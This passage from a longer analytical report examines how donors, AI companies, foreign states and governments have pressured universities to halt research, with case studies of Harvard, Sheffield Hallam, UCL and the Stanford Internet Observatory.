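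The recording seriously damages Donovan's credibility, which matters because the public evidence for what Elmendorf told her in August 2022 is mostly her word. It also supports one part of her story. Schrage's questions about how to define misinformation and who decides what is false closely resemble the ones Elmendorf sent her ten days later. Schrage, a former Facebook executive with a seat on a fundraising body, therefore probably influenced what the dean asked a critic of Facebook. Any scholar of misinformation should be able to answer these questions, and they were reasonable to ask, but deans rarely write to professors because a donor questioned them at a talk.

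The filing also overstates what some documents show. It says that colleagues suggested taking Donovan's name off publicity for the archive so as not to agitate the dean. But in the email it quotes, Sweeney's reason is that listing the team would let Facebook "claim bias before we even do anything". That sounds more like preparing for an attack by the company than giving in to it. Other documents fit Donovan's reading better. Sweeney later drafted a note for the dean to pass on to Schrage and Sandberg, explaining how Facebook could benefit from the archive, though Donovan doesn't know whether anyone sent it. According to the letter, notes from a team meeting in August 2022 record a worry that Schrage would upset the dean.

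### What remains unproved

The lawyers' letter quotes no message in which Meta, Schrage, Sandberg or the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative asks Harvard to act against Donovan. Its case for donor influence rests on the order of events, on friendships and on the similarity between the dean's questions and Facebook's arguments.

Some of the facts in the letter count against its claim. Ten days before the August meeting, Harvard's president invited Donovan to speak to the university's Global Advisory Council. She expected him to withdraw the invitation, but the dinner went ahead in October with about 100 influential guests. A university trying to hide her from the Zuckerbergs would probably not have done this. The $500 million had gone to the university as a whole, so a donor threatening to withdraw it would more likely have pressured the president than a dean whose school received none of it. Harvard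 also later published the leaked documents, although Donovan's lawyers complained that in October 2023 only people with credentials could read them.

The filing went to Harvard's president, the US education secretary and the Massachusetts attorney general. Harvard confirmed that its president had received it. The Education Department declined to comment, and the attorney general's office did not immediately respond to the *Crimson*. None of these accounts includes a finding by any of the three, so the claim that donors caused the closure remains an allegation.

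Even the undisputed facts should worry the three researchers with their unwelcome test of an AI model. Elmendorf told the *Crimson* that choosing projects, deciding what money to seek for them and judging when results are ready to publish are "elements of academic freedom that are left to the faculty members". Harvard's general counsel confirmed in writing that the university owns what its staff write for it. According to the letter, Harvard still held about $3.1 million of one donor's gift to the project when Elmendorf announced the closure, and he refused to consider returning it. So a staff researcher could raise millions of dollars and then lose her project, the unspent money and the rights to her work, without the school having to show that anything was wrong with her research. A dean who really was trying to please a donor could use the same rule, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

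The filing also describes an incident at McGill University, where Kevin Chan, a Facebook executive, sat on the advisory board of the public policy school. Donovan says that Chan disparaged the research of Taylor Owen, a professor there, at a board meeting and asked the school not to promote it on Twitter. She says Chan also offered money for a journalism programme, which McGill turned down after Owen objected. Donovan's account is second-hand, and she is not an ideal witness. If it is right, the company made its request openly and a professor had enough standing to stop the gift.

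### What AI companies now give universities

Harvard's pledge came from a founder's charity, but AI companies also deal with universities directly, and the deals of 2025 were large. In February, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. In March, OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a group of 15 research institutions that would share $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models. In August, Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools, mainly for American universities.

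Whether a researcher can publish an unwelcome result depends less on the size of the deal than on its clauses about who sees a draft, how long they can delay publication and what happens to the money if the company is unhappy. It also depends on what the company provides, because losing a grant affects a university differently from losing its chatbot.

Research grants create the most familiar kind of dependence, because people whose salaries depend on grants have to think about renewal. A grant from OpenAI to a university's medical school can also indirectly put pressure on a team testing OpenAI's models elsewhere on campus. The president's office deals with both groups, and the medical school may ask it to keep the testers quiet.

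Credits are vouchers for a company's own computing service or models. They cost the company less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on its products. A lab with $100,000 in credits from one developer will tend to study that developer's models and write its software around them. Credits can help pay for the thousands of test requests that adversarial research requires. But if the company disputed the result, the three researchers would need to rerun their tests, and the same company would decide whether they got any more credits.

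With a campus-wide licence, the university pays the company, so there is no gift to lose. The university can in principle use its power as a customer and buy from someone else, but switching is expensive and embarrassing once teachers have planned courses around a chatbot and administrators have praised it in public. *Why higher ed’s AI rush could put corporate interests over public service*, a social scientist's commentary reposted by AM 920 The Answer, notes that California State called itself the country's "first AI-powered university system". A researcher there who found that OpenAI's chatbot gave students dangerous advice would embarrass her own employer as well as the company.

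Joint centres are probably the hardest arrangement to leave. The same commentary describes the New Jersey AI Hub, which Princeton University set up with Microsoft, the computing company CoreWeave and the state government. The hub is to house AI start-ups on university land under a director from Princeton. If Princeton fell out with Microsoft over a critical paper, it would also have to consider the hub's tenants, its building and the state's governor. Princeton would not necessarily give way, but more people at the university would have a reason to want the dispute to end.

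These are reasons to expect pressure, but they don't establish that any university has yielded to an AI company. Donovan's case can't establish that either. It is relevant to AI mainly because many AI centres employ researchers on the same terms she had.

### Critical work from company-funded universities

Universities that take company money do publish work that embarrasses companies. One of the most influential audits of commercial AI came from the MIT Media Lab, which gets much of its income from corporate members. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student there, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft's research arm, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of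 lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Corporate funding did not prevent this study, and one of its two authors worked for a company whose product it criticised. But the project was easy to host because it needed no company data, only public photographs and ordinary access to products already on sale. As a student's work, it also needed little money. The Media Lab had dozens of corporate members, so no single one could ruin its budget by leaving. IBM and Microsoft responded mainly by promising better software. When a follow-up audit found similar errors in Amazon's product in 2019, Amazon publicly attacked the auditors' methods. A university can tolerate a public argument about methods much more easily than a lawsuit or a donor's threat to leave.

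A longer-running example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched with researchers from other universities in 2023. The index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. Stanford was one of the four universities where Abdalla and Abdalla found widespread ties to large technology companies, yet the index has repeatedly published poor scores for such companies. The average score was 37 in the first edition and 58 in the second, in May 2024. It fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The team had revised its criteria by then, so some of the fall may be because the new criteria were harder to meet.

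The index is stronger evidence than *Gender Shades* in one respect, because Stanford has kept hosting it through several editions and companies have had time to complain. It is weaker in another, because a bad mark for transparency is less damaging than a finding that a company's model helps people break into computers, which could drive away customers or bring in a regulator. Most people already suspected that these companies were secretive, and a company can improve its mark by publishing more. The index also comes from a centre headed by a Stanford professor, Percy Liang, so Stanford could not close it for the reason Harvard gave for closing Donovan's project.

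Both examples show that critical research is possible despite company money. Like other famous cases, they can't show how often that money stops such research. They do suggest that the safest projects are cheap, need nothing from the company, and are led by a professor or by a student who will graduate anyway.

### Have donors weakened universities' defences?

A donor might also do harm without objecting to a particular researcher, by changing how a university governs itself. In *How Decades of Corporate Capture Enabled Today's Assault on Universities*, Healy, Eaton and colleagues (2026) argue that fossil-fuel companies, conservative think tanks and networks of free-market donors worked for fifty years to gain influence over universities in the United States. They placed sympathetic scholars in posts, built research centres that the faculty did not oversee, and bypassed shared governance,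 in which professors help to run a university. When the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research grants in 2025 and investigated at least 75 institutions, the universities had little practice in resisting such pressure.

In *How elite universities got tangled up in politics and petroleum* (Yoder, 2026), Noel Healy, a geographer at Salem State University, says that private donors have for years offered universities money in return for a say in how they run their programmes. Some experts trace this strategy to a 1971 memo in which Lewis Powell, who soon afterwards joined the Supreme Court, urged the US Chamber of Commerce to defend business. Lieberwitz (2026), in a law journal, puts more weight on changes inside universities, arguing that they undermined academic freedom by acting like private companies, commercialising research, giving most teaching to people on insecure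 contracts and enlarging a top-down administration.

The evidence that donors sought influence is stronger than the evidence that their influence explains what happened in 2025. Healy and colleagues describe a history of campaigns, appointments and donor-backed centres, and then the government's attack. To show that donor influence made the attack worse, someone would need to compare universities that had a lot of it with similar ones that had little, and see which gave way sooner. Healy and colleagues themselves call for systematic research into corporate capture. Losing hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants would frighten even a university with no ties to oil companies, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of what happened.

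The argument applies only partly to AI. AI companies have not spent fifty years cultivating universities, and licensing a chatbot to a university doesn't place the company's allies on its faculty. But a joint centre that answers to a president and a corporate partner, with no faculty body in between, would fit the pattern Healy and colleagues describe. They also warn that universities that lose federal money will rely more on private donors, and AI companies are among the few donors that could replace much of that money.

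Healy and colleagues see professors as the best defence, because faculty unions and senates are outside the donor and board structures that make university leaders cautious. They want the faculty to oversee donor agreements. That could well have helped Taylor Owen at McGill. It would have helped Donovan less, since the Kennedy School's stated reason for closing her project was that research decisions belong to the faculty, and she was not a faculty member.

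## Can a foreign state make a university stop research?

A foreign state has no authority over a university in another country, but it can refuse visas, block websites and question people inside its own borders until the university's managers decide that a project is not worth continuing. Managers at Sheffield Hallam University in England made that decision in 2024, and university officials described how it happened in emails that later became public.

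### What a foreign state can threaten

A foreign state's obvious target in Britain is the fees that overseas students pay. The government caps what English universities may charge home students, so they charge foreign students much more and use the surplus to pay for research. According to the Higher Education Statistics Agency, overseas fees came to nearly £12 billion in 2022-23, a little under a quarter of British universities' income. In 2023-24, about 150,000 of the roughly 730,000 overseas students came from mainland China. The BBC's *China intimidated UK university to ditch human rights research, documents show* gives the Chinese embassy's figure of over 200,000, which may be higher because it includes people at schools and language colleges. If Chinese students pay an average of £20,000 a year, which is a guess, 150,000 of them bring in £3 billion.

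Many universities would struggle to withstand a boycott. England's regulator, the Office for Students, had 108 institutions under formal monitoring by the end of the 2024-25 financial year, up from 71 at the start of the cycle, according to Wonkhe's *OfS sets aside £660k to pay Sussex costs*.

A foreign state can send officers to a university's office or branch campus on its territory. Some British universities, such as Nottingham, have campuses in China, while Sheffield Hallam had only an office with local staff. English free speech law doesn't help much there, because it doesn't require universities to protect speech in their activities outside England.

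Joint research also exposes universities to pressure, because a foreign partner that supplies money, equipment or doctoral students can withdraw them. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told universities to review their links with the China General Technology Research Institute, which it said had "very strong ties" to Chinese intelligence. Simpson (2026), in *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, reported finding three papers that the institute had funded. MI5 was worried about spying rather than censorship, but a partner that pays for one department's engineering papers is also in a position to complain about another department's work on human rights.

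A state can also pressure individual scholars. Those who study China often need visas and access to archives, and many have colleagues or relatives there. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 of them for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020). About 9% said that in the past ten years the Chinese authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for an official interrogation. About 5% reported trouble getting a visa, and archives had turned away 26% of those who tried to use them. Nearly 70% agreed that self-censorship was a concern in the field, though this doesn't show how many censored themselves.

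The survey is several years old and asked about scholars' experiences in China, so it can't show how often universities give in to foreign pressure. It suggests that most China scholars never have a frightening encounter with the Chinese state. The risk is probably much higher for the few who work on subjects the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want studied. *The UK's China researchers need more courage* (Dunning, 2026) lists Tibet, Xinjiang, Taiwan and corruption among them. Dunning's research group, which studies only what happens in Britain, has faced attempted cyber attacks, impersonation and strange messages to relatives. He thinks that some activists exaggerate Chinese interference in universities and that some prominent people play it down.

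### How Sheffield Hallam stopped Laura Murphy's work

Laura Murphy is a professor of human rights and contemporary slavery at Sheffield Hallam. In 2021 she published a report linking the solar panel industry to the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in north-western China. China denies that such forced labour exists. The director of her centre wrote that colleagues were "exceptionally proud" of the work. Over the following months her unit published four more reports, on products including cotton and car parts.

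In August 2022, according to the documents the BBC saw, university officials noted in an email that China's foreign ministry had denounced the university. They worried that students and recruitment agents would boycott it. The university's intake from China, which was 500 students in 2018, had already fallen sharply during Covid and was still low. The same month, China blocked the university's websites and cut off its email. Students due to travel to Sheffield couldn't enrol online, read about their courses or arrange to be met at the airport.

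Late in 2023 Murphy took a career break to help the US government enforce its law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour. Soon after she left, her unit published a report on clothing. Smart Shirts, a Hong Kong company named in the report, sued the university for libel. The centre also had to remove from the report several companies it had named by mistake, according to Sourcing Journal's *Factually Incorrect Forced Labor Report ‘Irreparably Harmed’ Major Suppliers* (2024).

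On 18 April 2024, an official wrote that "things in Beijing have kicked off." According to a later internal risk summary by the university, three officers of the "National Security Service" had visited its office in China and questioned a local employee for two hours about the research and future publications. Their tone was threatening, and they made clear that the research had to stop. On another visit, officers said the internet problems were due to the Uyghur research on the university's website.

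It is unclear who these officers were. The BBC's *China academic intimidation claim referred to counter-terrorism police* points out that China does not appear to have an agency of that name. According to Domino Theory, the term probably refers to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The officers knew why the website was down, and they caused no further trouble once they got what they wanted.

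The officials' emails show how the university reached its decision. In May 2024 they wrote that Murphy's research had put the university's activity in China and Hong Kong at risk. In July they called keeping the business in China and publishing the research "untenable bedfellows". In August they wrote that ending the research was in the university's best interests, "despite significant offers of continued funding". By September the university had decided not to publish the unit's final report. Someone had told the officers, and "immediately relations improved", according to the risk summary.

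Withholding the report broke the university's agreement with the report's outside funders, so the university closed the unit and gave up the unspent money. Murphy says it laid off her whole research team. The university said that research groups normally stand down when an outside contract ends. That is often true, and in most disputes outsiders could not contradict it, but in this case the university's own officials had written that more money was on offer.

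When Murphy returned in early 2025, the university told her that she could not continue her research into supply chains and forced labour in China, citing its insurance and its duty of care to colleagues there and in Britain. It also told her to consider changing her field, according to a statement by her law firm, Leigh Day, *Sheffield Hallam University, recognising its failure to protect academic freedom* (2025). When her lawyers first wrote to the university, it denied that there was a ban.

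Murphy obtained the internal documents through a subject access request, which gives people in Britain a right to see the data an organisation holds about them. Shortly after releasing them, the university lifted the ban and apologised for some of its communications. It said it would place no specific restrictions on her research, but it proposed a new process for reviewing research. By November 2025 it had approved her latest project. She is not currently pursuing her legal action.

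### Did money decide it?

The university says that its decision "was not based on commercial interests in China" and that China is not a significant market for it. Only 73 of its 4,204 international students in 2024-25 (1.7%) came from China, according to *UK university caved to China pressure over forced labour research*.

That number reflects the market after China had blocked the university's websites for two years. The university wrote in the risk summary that the block had "undoubtedly had a negative impact on recruitment". Domino Theory, partly citing *The Telegraph*, reports 785 Chinese students at one time, 280 in 2021-22 and 170 "last year". These figures don't match the university's, perhaps because some count new students and others count everyone enrolled, but both sets show a steep fall.

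Sheffield Hallam's income from China and Hong Kong was small even before it fell. In 2021-22 it was £3.8 million, a little over 1% of the university's total income of roughly £300 million. The university offers this as evidence that money didn't matter. Together with the emails, however, it suggests that a state may need to threaten only a small part of a university's income to stop research.

Concern for staff safety is the best alternative explanation. Security officers had threatened an employee in a country where the university couldn't protect its staff, and any decent employer would take that seriously. Officials mentioned their duty of care in the August email. But the university could have closed the office and stopped recruiting in China. That would have removed the employee from the dispute, although the officers could still have reached him or her. The July email shows that officials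 saw a choice between publishing and keeping the business.

The university says that the emails should be read in context and don't represent its policy. Murphy accuses it of negotiating with a foreign intelligence service to give up her academic freedom in exchange for Chinese students. In BUILA's *UK uni maintains China research pause not tied to “commercial interests”*, the university replies that it never "proactively made contact" with Chinese security services. Both accounts could be factually correct, since staff could have told the officers about the decision when they next called.

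### The libel suit and the insurers

The Chinese embassy called the centre's reports fake and pointed out that some of their authors had taken American money. The US State Department, the US aid agency and the British Foreign Office have all funded Murphy's work on China. Governments, like companies, can skew a field by funding researchers whose findings suit them, so it is reasonable to check the evidence closely. The Smart Shirts case tested the clothing report in this way, and the report did badly.

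Before publication, the researchers had emailed retailers to say they had "significant evidence" that suppliers including Smart Shirts were sourcing materials and labour from Xinjiang. The university at first defended the report as true and in the public interest. A judge had to decide what the words meant before the parties could argue about whether they were true. The parties agreed to set aside a first ruling from late 2024. Nicklin (2025), in *Smart Shirts Limited v Sheffield Hallam University*, then ruled that the words meant there were grounds to investigate whether the company knew, or should have known, that its materials came from forced labour. The judge found this meaning defamatory, though it was fairly mild.

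The case never reached a full trial. The university apologised in court on 4 December 2025 (Barnard 2025, *Sheffield Hallam Uni Settles Forced Labor Libel Claim*). According to 5RB's *University retracts false ‘forced labour’ claims against Hong Kong company*, it accepted that the allegations were untrue, said it had found no evidence that Smart Shirts used materials made with forced labour, and withdrew the report. 5RB also says the researchers had turned down an offer to see how the company traced its materials. 5RB is the chambers of the barristers who acted for Smart Shirts, and defendants often settle to save money. Still, the university retracted the report publicly, and it is hard to blame a host for not defending a claim it had no evidence for.

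Because of the suit, the university's insurers also said they would no longer cover "any defamation, libel or slander" claims arising from its entire Social and Economic Research Institute, so one report left many unrelated researchers without this cover. A university in that position has good reason to delay a paper that names companies. It could pay a libel lawyer to read the draft, or publish the findings without the names.

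Insurance does not explain the university's other actions. The emails about protecting its business in China predate the court's first ruling on the clothing report. The university had also shelved a different report, which nobody had sued over, more than a year before the Smart Shirts retraction. And a libel risk could hardly justify telling a professor to stop studying a whole country.

### England's free speech law

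Murphy's lawyers relied mainly on the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023. It requires the governing bodies of English universities to take "reasonably practicable" steps to secure lawful speech for staff, students and visiting speakers. For academic staff this includes academic freedom, which the Act defines as the freedom to question received wisdom and put forward new, controversial or unpopular ideas without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion.

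The Office for Students' guidance, *Regulatory advice 24* (2025), suggests a three-step test. A university should first ask whether the speech is lawful, then whether there are reasonably practicable steps to secure it. If the university still restricts the speech, the restriction must have a basis in law and be proportionate under the European Convention on Human Rights.

In Murphy's case, a libellous sentence about Smart Shirts would fail the first step of the test, because the Act doesn't protect speech that breaks civil law. Research into forced labour in China is plainly lawful, so the university would have had to look for ways to let it continue, such as legal review, separate insurance or closing the Beijing office. A ban on a whole subject would then be very hard to defend as proportionate. Leigh Day argued that neither the lack of insurance nor unspecified worries about staff gave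 the university unlimited discretion, and that refusing to authorise any research on a particular country would be unlawful.

No court ruled on this argument, because the university gave way before a hearing. The lawyers had sent the formal letter required before a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. They also cited the professor's right to free expression and a 1986 Act. The timing may have mattered too. The 2023 Act's main duties took effect only on 1 August 2025, after the university had shelved the report, closed the unit and told Murphy to stop, but the lawyers could use the Act because the ban was still in place. A researcher whose contract had ended in 2024 would have had a much weaker claim.

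The reversal therefore shows that a determined professor can win with good lawyers, outside funding for the first stage of the case and damaging documents. It took her most of a year, and the apology came too late for the team, which the university had already sent away.

### What followed in 2026

The British government had already complained to Beijing about the case, and in November 2025 South Yorkshire Police referred it to counter-terrorism police. The allegations fell under a section of the National Security Act that makes it an offence to assist a foreign intelligence service. If prosecutors used that section against a university that gave in to threats, other universities would have a strong reason not to give in, but also a reason to keep quiet about any threats they received.

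In February 2026 the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed leaders from more than 70 universities. Ministers also announced £3 million for advice and a new channel for senior university leaders to report foreign interference, according to the UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference*. The channel would help a vice-chancellor who wants to resist such interference. At Sheffield Hallam, though, the researcher's complaint was about the managers, and the university says it did report relevant matters to the government.

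A complaints scheme that opened on 1 September 2026 is more useful to researchers. Present and former staff can complain for free to the Office for Students, which can recommend that a university reinstate a research programme and would normally publish the result with the university's name, according to the Office for Students' *OfS launches freedom of speech complaints scheme*. The scheme covers only what universities do, or fail to do, from that date, according to Browne Jacobson's *OfS launches free speech complaints scheme ahead of 1 September opening*. Murphy therefore could not have used it for the events of 2024.

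The scheme is also untested. Shortly before it opened, a campaign group for academic freedom told Times Higher Education that nobody had yet approached it with a definite plan to complain (*‘Untested’ legal issues loom for OfS’ new free speech scheme*). The regulator rewrote parts of its guidance in August 2026 after a court judgment in a case brought by the University of Sussex, and it has set aside £660,000 to pay the university's legal costs.

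From April 2027, universities will have to meet their free speech duties as a condition of registration, which will give the regulator power to act on serious and systemic failures. But the government intends to repeal a part of the Act, never brought into force, that would have let individuals sue universities for breaches. Phillipson (2026) told Parliament in *Higher Education* that the government is still reviewing whether to bring in the Act's measures on overseas funding, because it wants to be sure that new reporting rules would be worth the burden. Without those measures, outsiders will struggle to tell which universities a foreign state could hurt most.

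The regulator is preparing a statement of what it expects from universities' contracts with foreign states and institutions. Its 2024 draft guidance said that universities should end agreements that restrict free speech, and gave the example of visiting scholarships paid for by a foreign government, according to Times Higher Education's *Close overseas partnerships that harm free speech, says OfS* (2024). This could prevent a university from signing away its freedom in a contract, but Sheffield Hallam had no such contract with the officers who visited its office.

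### Pressure from a student, and pressure on a scholar

Michelle Shipworth, an associate professor at University College London, described the situation in Xinjiang as "modern slavery" in class, and a Chinese student complained to the university's equality officer of "mental distress". The university told Shipworth to change the course, citing its reputation among Chinese students and its commercial interests, according to RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, which draws on her statement to Parliament. Press reports in 2024 said her department also took her off the course.

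This dispute was about teaching, and nothing in that account suggests that Chinese officials were involved. That makes it more troubling in one way, because if managers restrict a course that future applicants might dislike for that reason, a foreign government benefits without having to threaten anyone. UCL also has more to lose than Sheffield Hallam, because it has far more Chinese students, over 10,000.

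Shipworth went public and has kept criticising university leaders. Early in 2026, UCL's provost warned that concern about China could slide into Sinophobia. Shipworth (2026) replied within days in *Dismissing concern about China as Sinophobia is a disservice to students*. She welcomes the government's new reporting channel but says senior university leaders have "significant blind spots".

Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, faced more direct intimidation. She studies the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that tries to win over people of Chinese descent abroad. In roughly the year before November 2018, burglars broke into her office twice and her house once, and Chinese security agents questioned her friends, according to Dunning. A mechanic then told her someone had tampered with her car's tyres. Brady believed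 she was targeted because of her research. The police investigated the break-ins but did not identify who was responsible.

Despite the intimidation, Brady kept her post and continued to research the same subject. But her university, Canterbury, did investigate her work in 2020, after she and two co-authors sent New Zealand's parliament a paper on links between the country's universities and the Chinese military. Other universities, which had their own Chinese partnerships, had complained about the paper. The review took months, during which more than 100 academics signed a letter supporting her, and Canterbury cleared her in December.

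### When the state owns the campus

Gulf states offer a clearer example of the risks of a branch campus. The government of Abu Dhabi paid for New York University's campus in the emirate, which opened in 2010. Andrew Ross, a professor at the university in New York, had studied the treatment of migrant construction workers in the Emirates. In March 2015 he learned at the airport in New York that the Emirates would not let him in. The university said that it supported the free movement of its staff but that governments control their own borders. Ross kept his job and could still publish in New York, but a government that was paying for part of his university had decided which of its professors could visit.

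Researchers who do get in may be arrested. In May 2018 the United Arab Emirates arrested Matthew Hedges, a doctoral student at Durham University who had been doing fieldwork on the country's security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, which he denied, and the president pardoned him a few days later. Durham had not given in to anyone, but after a case like that, a supervisor may steer the next student towards a safer subject or a different country. This can happen without the university making any decision that it would have to defend.

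### What this means for research on state use of AI

None of these disputes was about AI, but Murphy's came close. According to Leigh Day, the ban covered supply chains in China's critical minerals and advanced technology sectors. Murphy now plans to study forced labour in the supply chains of emerging technology.

Suppose a team wants to find out which companies supply the cameras, chips and face-recognition software that police use to watch Uyghurs. Much of the work would resemble Murphy's. Her team traced clothing through shipping records and other public sources, and this team could add government tenders, patents and company accounts. The work would not require a visa, so the state could not obstruct it by refusing one, as it often does. The state could take public records offline, but researchers can save copies early.

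The university could still lose fees, and researchers would still have relatives within the state's reach. An AI department may also be more exposed than a human rights centre. If it has joint projects with Chinese laboratories and recruits many of its doctoral students from China, the Chinese government could punish computer scientists for a report by law school colleagues. Those computer scientists might then ask the university to stop the research. Testing a Chinese model that anyone can download would be easier to host because the researchers need no cooperation from China, but an embarrassing result could provoke the same threats to student recruitment.

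Universities can host such work. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which traces the spyware that governments use against their critics, has withstood hostile states for years. But a report on surveillance would probably have to name companies, and naming companies was where Sheffield Hallam was most vulnerable. A camera maker could sue in London while its government blocked the university's website, even if the two never coordinated. The university's insurers might then withdraw cover long before a court considered whether the report was accurate.

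## Can a university's own government make it stop research?

A university's own government has powers that Beijing did not have over Sheffield Hallam. It can demand documents under threat of prosecution, cancel research grants and change the laws that researchers work under. In the United States, however, researchers have their best legal protection against the government, because the First Amendment binds officials but not companies. Researchers at Stanford University had that protection and a rich employer that paid for lawyers, and they won in court in July 2026, but their group had broken up two years earlier.

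### What the Stanford Internet Observatory did

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in June 2019 to study how people abuse social media and other new technology. The observatory's March 2023 fact sheet, *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, lists propaganda by foreign states, child safety and platforms' policies on self-harm among its subjects. Its work on American elections and vaccines got it into trouble.

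In the summer of 2020 the observatory set up the Election Integrity Partnership with a University of Washington research centre, a lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, and Graphika, a company that analyses social media. Most of the analysts were students. They looked for false claims about how to vote and for baseless claims that the election was rigged, such as stories about ballots in dumpsters. They opened a case file, or ticket, for each rumour. Some tips came from outsiders, including state and local election officials. When a post seemed to break a platform's rules, the analysts sometimes forwarded the ticket to the platform.

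They flagged 4,784 web addresses in this way, according to Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*. The platforms did nothing about 65% of them and acted on the rest, about 1,700, usually by adding a label that pointed to reliable election information. A second project, the Virality Project, tracked rumours about Covid vaccines and published briefings for health officials.

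Powerful politicians had reason to resist this research. The partnership reported that prominent accounts backing Donald Trump's claims about the election made more false statements than other accounts. The researchers also became much easier to attack because, besides publishing, they told companies about particular people's posts during the election.

### The charge of censorship by proxy

American officials may not suppress lawful speech. The observatory's critics argued that officials had got round this rule by passing complaints to Stanford students, who sent them on to Facebook and Twitter, which took the posts down. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made this case in a November 2023 report. The staff cited a 2020 email in which the head of the Atlantic Council's lab wrote that the lab had set up the partnership at the request of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure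 Security Agency, the federal body that helps to protect elections from hackers.

Stanford University denies this. It says the partnership was Stamos's idea and that the agency, which a Trump appointee then ran, did not ask for it. The observatory's only government money was a five-year grant of $748,437 from the National Science Foundation, and Stanford says none of it paid for work on the 2020 election or on vaccines.

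Critics also said that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets, but that was the analysts' count, made after the election, of tweets that mentioned the ten most widespread rumours. The analysts identified only 2,890 tweets as possibly breaking Twitter's rules.

The platforms' high refusal rate is good evidence that they did not treat the tickets as orders. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because a company could ignore most tickets and still feel pressured by a few. Stanford's best argument is that anyone may ask a company to take something down and the company may refuse, just as a reader may ask a newspaper for a correction.

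Stanford undercut this argument by claiming more than it needed to. Its fact sheet said that the partnership had made no recommendations to the platforms. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* quotes Judge Terry Doughty, who heard the main lawsuit, as writing that on some tickets the researchers had recommended removing posts linked to The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website. The House committee had already published the tickets, so opponents could check Stanford's statement against them.

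AI auditors could face the same charge. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling dates will probably tell the developer and may tell a government agency. If the developer then changes what the chatbot says about elections, a politician could call the auditor a go-between for government censors. The three researchers who tested a model's refusals are less likely to face this charge, because few politicians would defend a chatbot that helps hackers.

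### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities in 2023. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, the requests covered undergraduates and graduate students, and the committee published their names, which put them at risk of threats. A university can negotiate over a congressional subpoena, but courts seldom block one, and refusing to comply risks prosecution for contempt.

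Conservative groups also sued the observatory or its staff three times. America First Legal, an organisation founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, brought the main case, *Hines v. Stamos*, in Louisiana in May 2023. The plaintiffs were Jim Hoft, who runs The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who co-directs Health Freedom Louisiana. They sued Stanford, Stamos, his colleague Renée DiResta, Kate Starbird of the University of Washington and several organisations, accusing them of conspiring with the government to censor conservatives. They sought damages for a class they estimated at millions of people.

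Doughty was already hearing a related case, which Missouri and Louisiana had brought against the Biden administration. On 4 July 2023 he restricted much of the federal government's communication with social media companies and barred officials from working with Stanford on the disputed projects. An appeals court reversed the Stanford part in September. In December Stanford told the Supreme Court that universities have a First Amendment right to do research and discuss it with the government.

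The Supreme Court threw out the states' case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, meaning an injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy. Scientific American pointed out that the ruling helped the researchers but did not establish that the Constitution protected their activities.

The Louisiana suit continued. Doughty had refused the defendants' request to send it to private arbitration, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Arbitration of Suit Alleging Stanford Internet Observatory et al. Collaborated*. The defendants also argued that a Louisiana court had no power over them, and in December 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs collect documents and testimony about the defendants' links to the state. America First Legal called this a victory in *U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory*, and one of its lawyers was confident the evidence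 would show "active steps to censor citizens in Louisiana".

After 19 months, the court had still not considered whether Stanford had censored anybody. By June 2024, Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal defence. Even $2 million would be more than twice the observatory's entire five-year federal grant.

### How the group ended

Stamos stepped down as director in November 2023. DiResta, who led the research, left in June 2024 after Stanford did not renew her contract. Another contract expired that month, and other members of the eight-person team were told to look for new jobs. Platformer reported that the lab would do no more research on elections. Jordan took credit for the news on 14 June, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*.

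Stanford disputes that it gave in. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in a statement that the university had not dismantled it "as a result of outside pressure". The lab's founding grants would soon run out, and it was looking for more money. Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor and the lab's faculty sponsor, would take over its work on child safety, its journal and its annual conference. His team would also study the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 election.

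The group's temporary funding may well have been running out. But the university found millions for lawyers, so it could probably have found money for researchers too. If each of the eight posts cost $200,000 a year, which is a guess, keeping them all for another year would have cost $1.6 million. The attacks may also have contributed to the shortage, since a foundation has less reason to support a group whose staff may spend their time answering subpoenas.

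Stanford was itself a defendant, so it had to fight the lawsuit whatever it thought of the observatory, but it could choose whether to renew the contracts. Its legal spending is therefore weaker evidence that it supported the researchers than the size of the bill suggests.

DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, thanks Stanford for its legal defence but says the university did not want to fight in public or correct lies about the work. This criticism is a little unfair, because Stanford had published its fact sheet and a long rebuttal of the critics' claims. Neither would have helped her much once her contract ended. Hancock, a professor, stayed on to run what was left of the work.

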